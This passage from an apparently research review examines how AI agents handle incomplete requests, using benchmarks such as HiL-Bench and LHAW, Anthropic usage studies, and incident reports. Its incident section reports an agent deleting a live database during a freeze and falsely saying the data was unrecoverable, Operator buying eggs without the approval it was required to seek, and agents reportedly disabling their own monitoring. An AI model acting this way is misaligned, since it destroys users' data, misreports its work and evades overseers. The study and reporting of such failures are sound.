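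Comparisons with people suggest that simulated users are too easy to work with. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play customers in 165 customer-service tasks and compared them with 31 language models in the same role. The models were more cooperative, gave more of the information at the start, and showed less real uncertainty. Agents also succeeded more often with the models than with people. On a 100-point scale of similarity to human users, the best model scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other. The people were following a script that described what the customer wanted, so a customer who had not yet decided might differ from the models even more.

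*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that testing with simulated users overstated agents' performance on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on hard ones. Using a different model to simulate the user changed the success rate by up to 9 percentage points, which is larger than many of the differences between agents in LHAW.

Simulated users can also spoil a test by volunteering information. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes one that gave its phone number before the agent asked, which removed the step the task was meant to test. This is less of a problem in LHAW, where the user speaks only in reply to a question. Better checks on simulated users may take time to develop. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (November 2026) reports that three existing sets of checks all failed to detect when a simulated user gave one agent more favourable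 feedback than the others.

Drift-Bench gave its simulated users different personalities. Agents succeeded in 57 per cent of tasks with an "avoidant" user, who was reluctant to give details, and in 67 per cent with a "rational" one. All of these users had access to the original intention, so the gap reflects only how willingly they shared it.

### How deletions differ from ordinary omissions

People leave out different information from what these experiments remove. On Grice's account, a cooperative speaker omits what the listener can work out, whereas the LHAW formula gives the highest priority for removal to details that matter and that the agent cannot work out. The average fall from 100 to 47 per cent is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of ordinary omissions. It is better evidence of what happens when a speaker wrongly assumes that an important detail is obvious.

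Vijayvargiya and colleagues compared their summaries with natural reports that human reviewers had marked as unclear. The natural reports more often contained error messages, code and steps for reproducing the problem, which could help an agent infer the missing information. Some had as little detail as the summaries, such as a two-sentence request for a way to print a certain mathematical function as plain text. The researchers did not test agents on the natural reports because nobody had written complete versions for comparison. Deleting information artificially solves this problem because the researcher knows exactly what is missing, but the researcher or a model then chooses what to remove.

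For Noisy ToolBench, Wang and colleagues first looked at what people left out of requests on their own. Ten volunteers wrote 1,000 requests for 100 online tools. Of the faulty requests, 56 per cent lacked key information, 17 per cent contained errors, 15 per cent asked for something the tool couldn't do, and 11 per cent could refer to more than one thing. This suggests that missing details are more common than ambiguous ones, although ambiguity is harder for a reviewer to spot. The volunteers were writing for tools they had been assigned, and might have been less likely to forget a detail, such as the time for an alarm, if they had really needed the result.

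## Experiments on whether agents ask, and when

Agents in LHAW and in the main runs of Ambig-SWE were warned that information might be missing. In ordinary use, an agent has to notice the gap itself, often partway through the work. It then has to judge that it can't find the missing information on its own, and ask while the answer can still change the result.

### Gaps that appear once work has begun

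Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark) Do Agents Know When to Ask for Help?*, built 300 tasks of this kind at Scale AI. They started with 150 software problems from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database questions from the BIRD benchmark, all of which leading models could already solve. Human annotators then put three to five gaps into each task, 1,131 in all. Missing facts make up 42 per cent of the gaps, such as a question about "quick pit stops" that doesn't say how short a quick stop is. Ambiguities make up 36 per cent, such as "countries in the Middle East", which people list differently. Contradictions make up 22 per cent, such as a question that asks about schools in northern California and then names southern ones.

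The annotators edited the code, the databases and their documentation as well as the requests, so an agent can't see most of the gaps at the start. In one check on the database questions, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the gaps when it had full access, but only 11 per cent when it couldn't look inside the databases. The rate fell least for contradictions, because the conflicting statements are often in the request itself.

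Each task also had to be one that the reference models solved at most 5 per cent of the time without a way to ask, and that at least one model solved nearly 90 per cent of the time with all the answers supplied. Lucky guesses and lack of skill therefore explain little of how agents perform when they can ask for the answers. As in LHAW, though, the gaps are unlike ordinary omissions, because the annotators had to reject any that an experienced developer could fill with a common default, such as three retries after a failed connection.

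The agent asks questions through a tool that runs a language model, Llama 3.3 70B. If a question targets one of the listed gaps, the tool returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". It resolves only one gap at a time, even when the question covers several. Compared with human labels, it wrongly rejected about one valid question in eleven. The tool can't reveal answers unprompted, as some simulated users do, but it is much stricter than an office manager, who would probably try to work out what a vague question meant.

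### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues wanted a score that would fall both when an agent asks too little and when it asks too much. They used precision (P), the share of the agent's questions that target a real gap, and recall (R), the share of the gaps that it resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

Ask-F1 = 2 · P · R / (P + R)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent finds four of them by asking 50 questions. Its recall is 4/5, or 80 per cent, and its precision is 4/50, or 8 per cent. Ask-F1, the harmonic mean of the two, is then 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5 per cent. An ordinary average would be 44 per cent, so the harmonic mean gives a much lower score to an agent that asks too many questions. An agent that found the same four gaps with five questions would score 80 per cent.

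Ask-F1 counts every gap as equally important and every question as equally annoying. An agent that asks one good question and leaves the other four gaps open has a precision of 100 per cent and a recall of 20 per cent, which gives an Ask-F1 of 33 per cent. That is more than double the score for the 50 questions, and it is the same whether the open gaps would waste five minutes or delete a customer's records.

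### Results on HiL-Bench

The first two columns of figures give pass@3.

| Tasks and model | All answers supplied | Agent has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 58% |
| Databases, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 45% |
| Databases, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 32% |
| Databases, GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 22% |
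| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 30% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 41% |
| Software, GPT-5.3 Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 33% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 36% |

The best results were thus 39 per cent on databases and 9 per cent on software. (The running text of *HIL-BENCH* gives 38 and 12 per cent, and a range of 64 to 91 per cent with all answers supplied, probably from before a revision of the table.)

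Part of the collapse occurs because a task fails if even one gap stays open, and a database task has four on average. If Opus 4.6 finds each gap with a probability of 0.61, independently of the others, it finds all four in 14 per cent of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36 per cent of the time, close to the 39 per cent it achieved. An agent can therefore notice most gaps and still fail most tasks. By the same calculation, GPT-5.4 should have passed fewer than 1 per cent of the database tasks, but it passed 17 per cent. Its questions were probably concentrated in tasks whose gaps were easy to spot.

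Trinh and colleagues classified more than 3,600 failed runs and found that the GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without detecting any gap. In one task, GPT-5.4 had to find mentorship badges but dropped the word "mentorship" and searched for any badge. Opus 4.6 more often recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. It did this in 45 per cent of the failures in which it pursued the wrong objective, but that is 9 runs out of 20, all without a way to ask. When it could ask, the figure was 8 out of 20, compared with 12 out of 34 for GPT-5.3 Codex. This comparison is weak evidence that each family of models has its own way of failing, though the idea may be right.

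### Newer models and commercial products

Models have improved quickly on these tasks. In the latest version of *HIL-BENCH*, GPT-5.5 passed 32 per cent of the software tasks and 27 per cent of the database tasks. By 5 December 2026, Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page listed Muse Wonder at 80 per cent, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77 and Grok 4.7 at 76, each with a margin of about 4 points either way. These figures are apparently pass@3 over both kinds of task.

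Some of the rise must come from a change in the testing, because older models also score higher in the ranking than in the paper. Opus 4.6 rose from 24 to 38 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 20 to 35, while GPT-5.4 hardly changed. Even within the ranking, the best score is twice that of Opus 4.6. The newer models may be better at noticing gaps, or their developers may have trained them on similar tasks, since 200 of the 300 tasks are public. The score counts only solved tasks, so a model could also have raised its score by asking many more questions.

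Skill at well-specified work remains a poor guide to how well an agent does when it has to ask. In Scale Labs' overview of its benchmarks, Claude Opus 5 leads the second version of SWE-Bench Pro with 99 per cent, and Gemini 4 Argon is just behind. On HiL-Bench they score 57 and 62 per cent respectively. The harnesses and tasks differ, so the gap of about 40 points is only a rough measure of how much performance drops when an agent has to ask.

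All the HiL-Bench runs so far used one research harness. Trinh, Luu and colleagues (*HiL-Dynamics*, May 2026) ran the tasks in products that developers use. Most of these products have their own tool for asking the user questions, but the agents hardly used it. Some of the products discourage or block questions once the agent has finished planning, which is when many of these gaps appear.

The researchers then rewrote the instructions and added their own question tool. After they told Codex with GPT-5.5 that it must ask and would fail otherwise, it rose from 7 to 53 per cent, and its average number of questions rose from 0.5 to 4.7. Their best result for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 was a rise from 3 to 15 per cent. It responded more to a rule against inferring answers from the existing code than to commands to ask.

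So GPT-5.5 could already find many of the gaps, but its default set-up kept it from asking about them. The warning "you will fail if you do not ask" is true in HiL-Bench because every task there contains gaps. In an office, the same warning would also apply to complete requests, which need no questions. In the Ambig-SWE experiments, strong encouragement to ask made one older model question nearly every complete report.

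### How long an answer stays useful

An agent that does ask may ask too late. Gulati and colleagues at PwC measured how quickly an answer loses value as the agent works. They ran 84 of LHAW's incomplete requests under seven conditions each, for more than 6,000 runs in all. In one condition the agent had the complete request, and in another it never received the missing detail. In the other five, a message from the user supplied the detail at 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model needed with the complete request. If the model needed 20 actions, the 10 per cent message came at action 2. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on their ability to notice that a detail was missing.

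They expected the value of information to obey a bound:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) · (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of knowing the detail from the start, and C(t) is the share of the work already committed at time t. Suppose it would save the office manager 60 minutes if the agent knew from the start that "clean up" means archive. Once a quarter of the work depends on the wrong reading, the answer can save at most 45. (Gulati and colleagues define C as the share of actions so far that depend on the missing detail. Taken literally, a single dependent first action would make C equal to 1 and the answer worthless, so C has to be a share of the whole job for the formula to make sense.)

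The bound assumes that nobody can undo committed work. That holds for deleted files but not for archived ones, where a late answer may be worth more than the formula allows. A late answer may also be worth much less if agents make mistakes when revising their work. In one task, agents learned halfway through that all the figures in a budget report should be in thousands, and they sometimes introduced rounding errors when they rescaled what they had already written.

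Gulati and colleagues expected C to rise fastest for a missing goal, since nearly every later action depends on it, and more slowly for a missing input, such as the location of the data, which an agent can partly find out by exploring. Their pass@3 results, in per cent, were:

| Benchmark and missing detail | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
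| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| MCP-Atlas, constraint | 12 | 17 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 20 | 11 | 8 | 10 | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 29 | 23 | 21 | 25 | 21 | 21 | 19 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
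| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

The clearest pattern is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas. Supplying the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task gave almost the full benefit, with 78 per cent success against 40 per cent without it. Most of the benefit was gone by 30 per cent and all of it by 70. One task called for data in a form suitable for a spreadsheet. The user wanted CSV, a plain table format, but the agents chose JSON. An answer at 10 per cent prevented the mistake. At 50 per cent, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90 per cent all three had already finished in the wrong format. These results cover only 18 pairings of a task with a model, of which 14 succeeded with the earliest answer and 7 with the latest.

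On TheAgentCompany, agents usually failed even with complete requests, so answers to their questions could not help much. When the goal was missing, results with an answer, whatever its timing, were within 4 points of results without one. Agents solved none of the tasks with missing constraints under any condition. The other two benchmarks had too few tasks with missing background knowledge to show a pattern.

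Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but their results don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, an answer 90 per cent of the way through still beat no answer for every type of detail, by 12 points for constraints and 25 for goals. The only noticeable drop below the no-answer result after the midpoint was for inputs on MCP-Atlas, at 90 per cent, and it amounted to about two of 28 pairings. In their discussion, they say that the benefit fades gradually, with no sharp cut-off.

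The SWE-Bench Pro rows also need some caution, because they make the decline look flatter than it would be on longer tasks. With the complete request, a model finished some of these tasks in one action, so all five messages arrived at action 1 and "late" answers came no later than early ones.

### When agents ask of their own accord

To compare real questions with these timings, Gulati and colleagues let three models question a simulated user in 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of its sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked, although all three had been told that critical information might be missing.

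Gulati and colleagues call GPT-5.2 an "over-clarifier" because it asked questions in half of the sessions. This seems wrong, since every session had something missing and the model may well have asked too rarely. It succeeded in only 3 per cent of sessions, compared with 11 per cent for Sonnet, but the two models differ in many ways besides the questions they ask.

They also conclude that no model asks at the best time. Asking at the 43 per cent point is late for a missing goal by the MCP-Atlas curve but, as they note, acceptable for a missing input. However, the sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where the timing of a goal made no measurable difference, so the conclusion depends on applying one benchmark's curve to another.

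The bound suggests how an agent can settle its goals within the first few actions and still explore enough to find what is missing. Exploration matters because on HiL-Bench, an agent that can't explore finds only a tenth of the gaps. C rises only with actions that depend on the missing detail, and looking around usually doesn't. On TheAgentCompany, none of the work before the 10 per cent mark was wasted, because opening a browser and finding the right page are necessary however the instruction is read. The agent with the customer files could list the folders, discover that "old" fits two different sets of files, and ask before moving the first one. It could ask the manager "Delete or archive?" immediately, because that question needs no exploration.

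### A separate check for gaps

An agent working on a task may have trouble noticing that the task is unclear. Edwards and Schuster (2026), in *Ask or Assume?*, therefore split the work between two agents. One writes the code, and the other reviews its planned actions and asks for clarification if something is missing. On incomplete versions of SWE-Bench Verified, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair resolved 69.4 per cent of the tasks, compared with 61.2 per cent for a single agent. The pair also asked fewer questions on simple tasks than on complicated ones.

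In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried the method on shorter programming problems and found a smaller advantage. They used 419 incomplete requests and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions for each, and compared the agents' questions with a list of the questions each request called for. They also tested a new method of their own and ClarifyGPT, an older method that writes several programs from the same request and asks a question if the programs behave differently. The figures are averages over four models.

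| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 42% | 19% | 25% |
| Separate checking agent | 33% | 24% | 27% |
| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% | 20% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% | 41% |

The checking agent found more of the gaps than the agent given plain instructions, but a larger share of its questions didn't address a real gap. ClarifyGPT found still more gaps and asked an even larger share of needless questions, partly because it asks when two programs behave differently, which can happen when one of them has a bug.

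CONTRA tests each question before asking it. The model first lists many questions, each with two plausible answers, and drops those that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it writes three programs that assume one answer and three that assume the other, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if, on some input, at least two of the three programs in each group agree on a result and the two groups' results differ. Like the value-of-information formula, this test discards a question when every answer would lead to the same action.

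Removing the test raised GPT-5-mini's recall from 35 to 39 per cent but lowered its precision from 36 to 28 per cent. The test also requires a task where the agent can safely try several versions. For the customer files, the agent could list what it would move under each reading and compare the lists, but it couldn't compare two versions of an email by sending both. Fang and colleagues scored the questions, so their figures don't establish how much better the finished programs were.

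Changing only the agent's instructions takes less work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, the agent rates two things at each step: its confidence in the next action and its doubt about the request. A doubt of 0.5 means that the user probably has a preference they didn't state. The agent has to ask when its doubt is above a set threshold. Separate ratings matter because an agent can be certain that a command will archive the files without knowing whether the manager wanted them archived.

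### Training agents to ask

Instructions work better in some products than in others, as the results for Codex and Claude Code showed, and several groups have tried training instead. Trinh and colleagues turned Ask-F1 into a reward. During training, the model earned 0.3 points for a question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for one that was irrelevant or repeated. At the end, it also earned points equal to the share of the gaps it had found.

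In a task with four gaps, each new gap the agent finds is worth 0.3 points at once and 0.25 at the end, and a question that finds none loses 0.1. A question with probability h of finding a gap gains 0.55h − 0.1(1 − h) points on average, which is positive whenever h is above about 15 per cent. The agent that asked 50 questions and found four of five gaps would score −2.6, worse than the zero for saying nothing. Finding four of the five with only five questions would score 1.9.

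Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 new ones. Precision, recall and the share of tasks solved all rose. Training on database tasks also improved the model's questions about software, and training on software tasks improved its questions about databases. They conclude that the model learned a general ability to detect uncertainty that it can't resolve. The improvement in precision supports this conclusion, because a model that had merely learned to ask more would probably have missed more often. But every training and test task contained at least three gaps, so the model may have partly learned that something is always missing. Checking this would require a test on complete requests.

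Deng and colleagues reward a question for raising the probability the model assigns to the user's true goal. They tested this method on simulated customer service, training a very small model to step in with questions while a separate agent did the work. Across five agents, success rose by 3.7 per cent, with an average of 0.3 extra steps.

A more detailed comparison shows how easily such training can go wrong. With one agent and no questions, the average success rate was 15.4 per cent. When the small model was added before training, it asked 4.2 questions per task and the success rate was 14.9 per cent, so its questions were useless or slightly harmful. After training with the information-gain reward, it asked 1.3 questions per task and success rose to 17.8 per cent. Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. That worked equally well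 in online retail, where the training took place, but in airline service success fell from 14.3 to 8.0 per cent. There were only 50 airline tasks, so a difference of a few points means little. The 6-point fall is more worrying, and suggests that another model can approve of a question that doesn't help.

In their set-up, the small model considers asking only after the agent has used a tool and seen the result, a limitation that the scores don't reflect. This is fine when a search fails, but after a deletion it is too late to ask. In the software maintenance runs that Ji and colleagues studied, agents often changed the wrong object, and to prevent this they would have had to ask before the first command.

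### Too many questions or too few

In an example from *ClarEval* (2026), a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests, three models responded differently to the word "organize". GPT-5 Coder asked whether the user wanted the list sorted, and in which direction. Qwen2.5-Coder asked about the structure of the items and how to handle their ID numbers, and took three turns to reach the sorting order, which required two extra replies from the user. CodeLlama 70B asked nothing and sorted the list by ID, lowest first, producing a program that looks finished but may be wrong.

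On HiL-Bench, failing to ask was a much more common fault than asking too broadly among the models first tested. Database tasks had four gaps to ask about, but GPT-5.3 Codex asked only 1.0 question per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked too broadly on these tasks, and only about a third of its 6.6 questions per task were about a gap.

On database tasks, Opus 4.6 asked 2.8 more questions than GPT-5.4 and found about 1.5 more gaps. At 5 minutes a question, the figure used earlier for the office manager, finding each additional gap took about 9 minutes of the user's time. Asking fewer questions, as GPT-5.4 did, would be better only if an open gap wasted less time than that. This seems unlikely, since the gaps were chosen because they ruin the result.

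The comparison is closer on software tasks. Opus asked 4.7 questions per task to GPT-5.4's 1.8 but found only about 0.27 more gaps, and each additional gap took about 54 minutes to find. GPT-5.4 scores higher on Ask-F1, at 36 per cent against 30. That ranking is right if a gap left open wastes 30 minutes, but not if it wastes 600. Opus also solved more of the tasks, 9 per cent against 1, though both rates are too low to be much use to a developer.

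These calculations apply to requests that are known to have gaps. Under the simple rule for asking, an agent should ask the manager a 5-minute question about every request only if more than one request in twelve has a gap that would waste 60 minutes. An agent that can tell complete requests from incomplete ones would save most of the time spent on questions, but HiL-Bench doesn't test that ability because all its requests are incomplete.

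## Records and incident reports from deployed agents

Every task in HiL-Bench has gaps that its builders put there deliberately. Companies that run agents keep records of what happens when people at work happen to leave gaps in requests whose results they actually want. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published two large studies of such records from Claude Code, its programming agent. In both, a language model classified the sessions, partly to protect users' privacy.

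### How often Claude Code asks

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on about 500,000 interactive sessions from late 2025 and early 2026. It divides each session into turns, which start when the agent begins work and end when it finishes, asks a question, or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by early January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

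The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Retellings often say instead that, on the most complex tasks, the agent asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it. Anthropic made that comparison too, in a summary of its findings that Kostov copied to a forum for investment professionals in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*. Both comparisons can be true. *What Anthropic's Agent Autonomy Research Means for Your Content Operations* (2026), a blog post by the software vendor Cosmic, reports that on the most complex tasks the agent asked questions in 16.4 per cent of turns and people interrupted it in 7.1 per cent, a ratio of 2.3. If these figures and the first comparison are both right, the agent asked in fewer than 8.2 per cent of turns on the simplest tasks.

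Anthropic takes the increase as a sign that the model has some awareness of its own uncertainty. It adds that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. It also says that features such as Plan Mode, in which the agent proposes a plan before changing anything, may affect how often the agent asks.

Even with this increase, the agent could be catching a smaller share of the gaps in complex tasks. Suppose that 10 per cent of turns on simple tasks and 50 per cent of turns on complex ones contain a gap worth asking about. An agent that asks in 7 per cent of the simple turns and 16 per cent of the complex ones, and only where there is such a gap, asks more than twice as often on complex tasks. But it asks about 70 per cent of the gaps in the simple tasks and only 32 per cent of those in the complex ones. These gap rates are invented and could be far from the real ones,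 which nobody knows because a usage log records the questions but not the gaps.

### Why the agent stops and why people interrupt

Anthropic also had Claude sort the reasons for a sample of 500,000 completed turns and 500,000 interruptions. The most common were:

| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
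| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

The 13 per cent is a share of the agent's stops, not the share of requests that were vague. It may understate how often the agent checked what people meant, because a choice between approaches, such as whether to delete or archive, can settle what a request means. Other choices can concern details that the person doesn't care about, so the share of stops that dealt with meaning could be anywhere from 13 per cent to nearly half.

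People who interrupted to supply context or corrections usually knew something the agent had not found out. Some of these interruptions must have corrected a misreading and others faulty code, so the 32 per cent includes both interpretation and execution errors. The people who changed their requirements partway through may not have decided what they wanted at the start.

Experienced users interrupted about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for people who had used the product about ten times. They also let the agent run without approving each action in more than 40 per cent of sessions, twice the share among new users. If 32 per cent of experienced users' interruptions gave context or corrections, they interrupted for that reason in about 3 per cent of turns. The agent probably needed correcting more often than that. Half of all turns end within about 45 seconds, before many users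 could object. A user who notices a misreading afterwards sends another message instead of interrupting, and if the user never notices it, there is no sign of it in the log.

A falling number of interruptions is just as hard to interpret. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025. The agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same months, which makes it less likely that staff had simply stopped checking, although Claude also judged whether those tasks succeeded.

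### Who makes the decisions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (June 2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each to the person or the agent. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what would count as finished. Execution decisions were about which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run. On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

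This looks much like the partnership Licklider imagined in 1960, with people setting the goals and machines doing the routine work. But the agent still made about 30 per cent of the planning decisions, and the distinction between planning and execution differs from the one between interpreting a request and carrying it out. In programming, somebody who wants a fault repaired rarely minds which file it is in, so it makes sense to count "which files to change" as execution. In the office manager's request, deciding which files to change is most of the interpretation. Under this method, the manager could be counted as making every planning decision even if the session went badly wrong over the meaning of "old".

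The model also could not attribute decisions it did not recognise. If an agent takes "old" to mean unchanged for three years and never mentions another possibility, the transcript may contain nothing that looks like a decision.

The agent took more actions per message when it made more of the decisions: about 8 when people made over 80 per cent of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made over 80 per cent of the planning decisions. In the longer runs, the agent builds more actions on an early wrong choice before the person's next message.

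### Precise requests and successful sessions

The June study also rated each person's expertise at their task on a five-point scale from novice to expert. An accountant who has never used the programming language Python, but can say exactly which rules a script must enforce when it reconciles accounts, counts as an expert at that task. The model based its rating on how precisely the person phrased directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and whether they corrected the agent more often than it corrected them.

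It then judged from the transcript whether each person had achieved their goal. A session counted as a verified success if it also contained firm evidence, such as passing tests, code saved to the project's history or the user's explicit confirmation. Novices reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher in 28 to 33 per cent. Novices reached at least partial success in 77 per cent of sessions, and the more experienced groups in 91 to 92 per cent. These comparisons adjust for the kind of work, its estimated value, the month, the subject and whether the user had a software-related job.

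This study does not show that precise requests double the chance of success, although its result fits the experiments in which removing details from a request made agents fail. Precision was only one part of the expertise rating, and people who phrase a request well probably also know more about the task, so they can notice a wrong answer and explain what is wrong with it. The rating also depended on who corrected whom, which partly describes how the session went, so some of the link between expertise and success may come from how the study measured expertise. LHAW provides much stronger evidence about precision because it changed only the request.

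Some of the experts' advantage appeared after the first request. Among sessions that ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, verified success rose from 4 per cent for novices to 15 per cent for experts. Novices gave up with nothing working and no code written in 19 per cent of these sessions, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Success seems to depend on correcting the agent when it goes wrong as well as on giving it a good instruction.

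Programming skill mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for everyone else. An office manager who knows which records the company has to keep may therefore be better able to direct a clean-up than a programmer who doesn't.

Anthropic's success figures exclude the 7.7 per cent of sessions in which the model could find no clear goal, or about 31,000 of the 400,000 sampled. Some users in these sessions may have been exploring, and others may not have decided what they wanted. The success rates therefore cover only requests in which the model could identify a goal, and they probably exclude some of the hardest cases for an agent to interpret.

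Agents' work is also relatively easy to check in programming. Anthropic points out that people can test software and compare versions before releasing it, whereas checking work in other fields may take as much expertise as doing it. Claude Code is increasingly used in such fields, with writing and data analysis growing from about 10 to 20 per cent of sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

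### How the records compare with the experiments

Usage records have some advantages over the experiments. The people in them have their own goals, may be undecided, and don't have a list of the details somebody has removed. They can also stop using the product if questions annoy them.

HiL-Bench, by contrast, has a list of the gaps, so a researcher can count the ones an agent missed. Agents' skill at asking looks much lower on HiL-Bench than Anthropic's account might suggest. The two sources are consistent, because an agent could ask in a sixth of its turns on hard tasks and still overlook most of the gaps that would ruin the result. The gaps in HiL-Bench are also harder to fill than most ordinary omissions.

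Even the rates at which agents ask for clarification are hard to compare. *ClarifyCodeBench and the Clarification Gap* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.29 rounds of clarification per task in a test of coding agents. Cosmic's figure of 16.4 per cent is a share of turns and covers only the most complex goals; a typical session has about four turns. Converting one figure into the other would require knowing how many turns each task took and how many of the requests were unclear.

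The larger difficulty is that real requests come with no record of the correct result. The researchers in the June study couldn't ask people whether they had got what they wanted, so a model had to judge from the transcript. If the office manager never typed that "old" meant former customers, the judging model has no more information about this than the agent had, and may well make the same mistaken assumption and record a success. After the Strasbourg crash, by contrast, investigators could compare the aircraft's descent with the slope on the crew's chart.

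Surveying users a week later about whether the result was what they had meant would help fill this gap. It would miss misreadings users had not yet discovered, but the answers would come from the people whose intentions are in question.

### Operator and the eggs

Incident reports usually include the user's account of what happened. In February 2025, Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist at The Washington Post, tried Operator, an OpenAI agent that used a web browser on a person's behalf. He asked it to "find the cheapest set of a dozen eggs I can have delivered" and gave it an address. Operator also needed logins for grocery delivery services for the search. It bought a dozen eggs and had them delivered for $31.43, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems.

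This was probably an interpretation error, since Fowler had asked for information and Operator bought eggs. Operator needed the same details to search for the eggs as to buy them, so no detail was missing that might have made it stop. OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* explains that the agent hands control back to the user when it gets stuck, but an agent can misread a request and act on the misreading without getting stuck. If cheaper eggs were available, Operator also made an execution error.

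The purchase also broke a standing rule. According to Futurism, OpenAI wrote when it launched Operator that the agent should ask for approval before any significant action, "such as submitting an order". If Operator had asked, Fowler would have learned of the misreading in time to stop the purchase, because the purchase was itself the mistake. A user learns less from an approval request when the mistake lies in how the agent chose the files.

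Operator may also have interpreted "find" correctly but mistakenly gone on to buy the eggs once they were in the basket. The order alone doesn't show which explanation is right. OpenAI acknowledged the failure and later said that ChatGPT's agent would ask permission before making a purchase, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people. That safeguard works under either explanation, provided the agent follows it.

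### Replit and the database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from Replit when the agent deleted a live database. The deletion happened during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", Fortune (2025) reported. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025).

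No reasonable reading of a freeze allows the agent to delete the database. In Miller's terms, Lemkin had stated a negative constraint, and the agent broke it. This is closer to an execution error than to an interpretation error, since the instruction was clear. If the agent had asked a clarifying question, Lemkin would have repeated what he had already said.

The agent later admitted to running commands without authorisation, but its statements are poor evidence of why it did so. It told Lemkin that the data could not be restored. Vanlightly recounts that Lemkin tried the restore function anyway and recovered the data. The Stack found that Replit's introductory documentation described this function. The loss was therefore much smaller than it had seemed, but a user who believed the agent might not have tried to restore the data.

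Agents in AM-Bench complied 98.7 per cent of the time when requests were complete, which suggests that stating a ban usually works. But at that rate, an agent would have about a 73 per cent chance of breaking a ban at least once in 100 independent runs. The benchmark's tasks tempted agents to break the rules, so agents may break bans less often in real use. When one violation can delete a live database, removing the agent's permission to change the database is safer than relying on a ban in the request.

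### Instructions taken as permission

According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents had treated routine coding instructions as permission to do more than anyone had asked, and said it did not yet have a "satisfying explanation".

If the wording led the agents to infer a wider permission, they misinterpreted the instructions, and clearer ones might have prevented the errors. If they would have done the same under almost any wording, something else caused their behavior, and a more careful request would not have helped. A report of a single incident can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment could by varying the instruction and keeping the task the same, as Ji and colleagues did with software maintenance.

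### Which incidents people hear about

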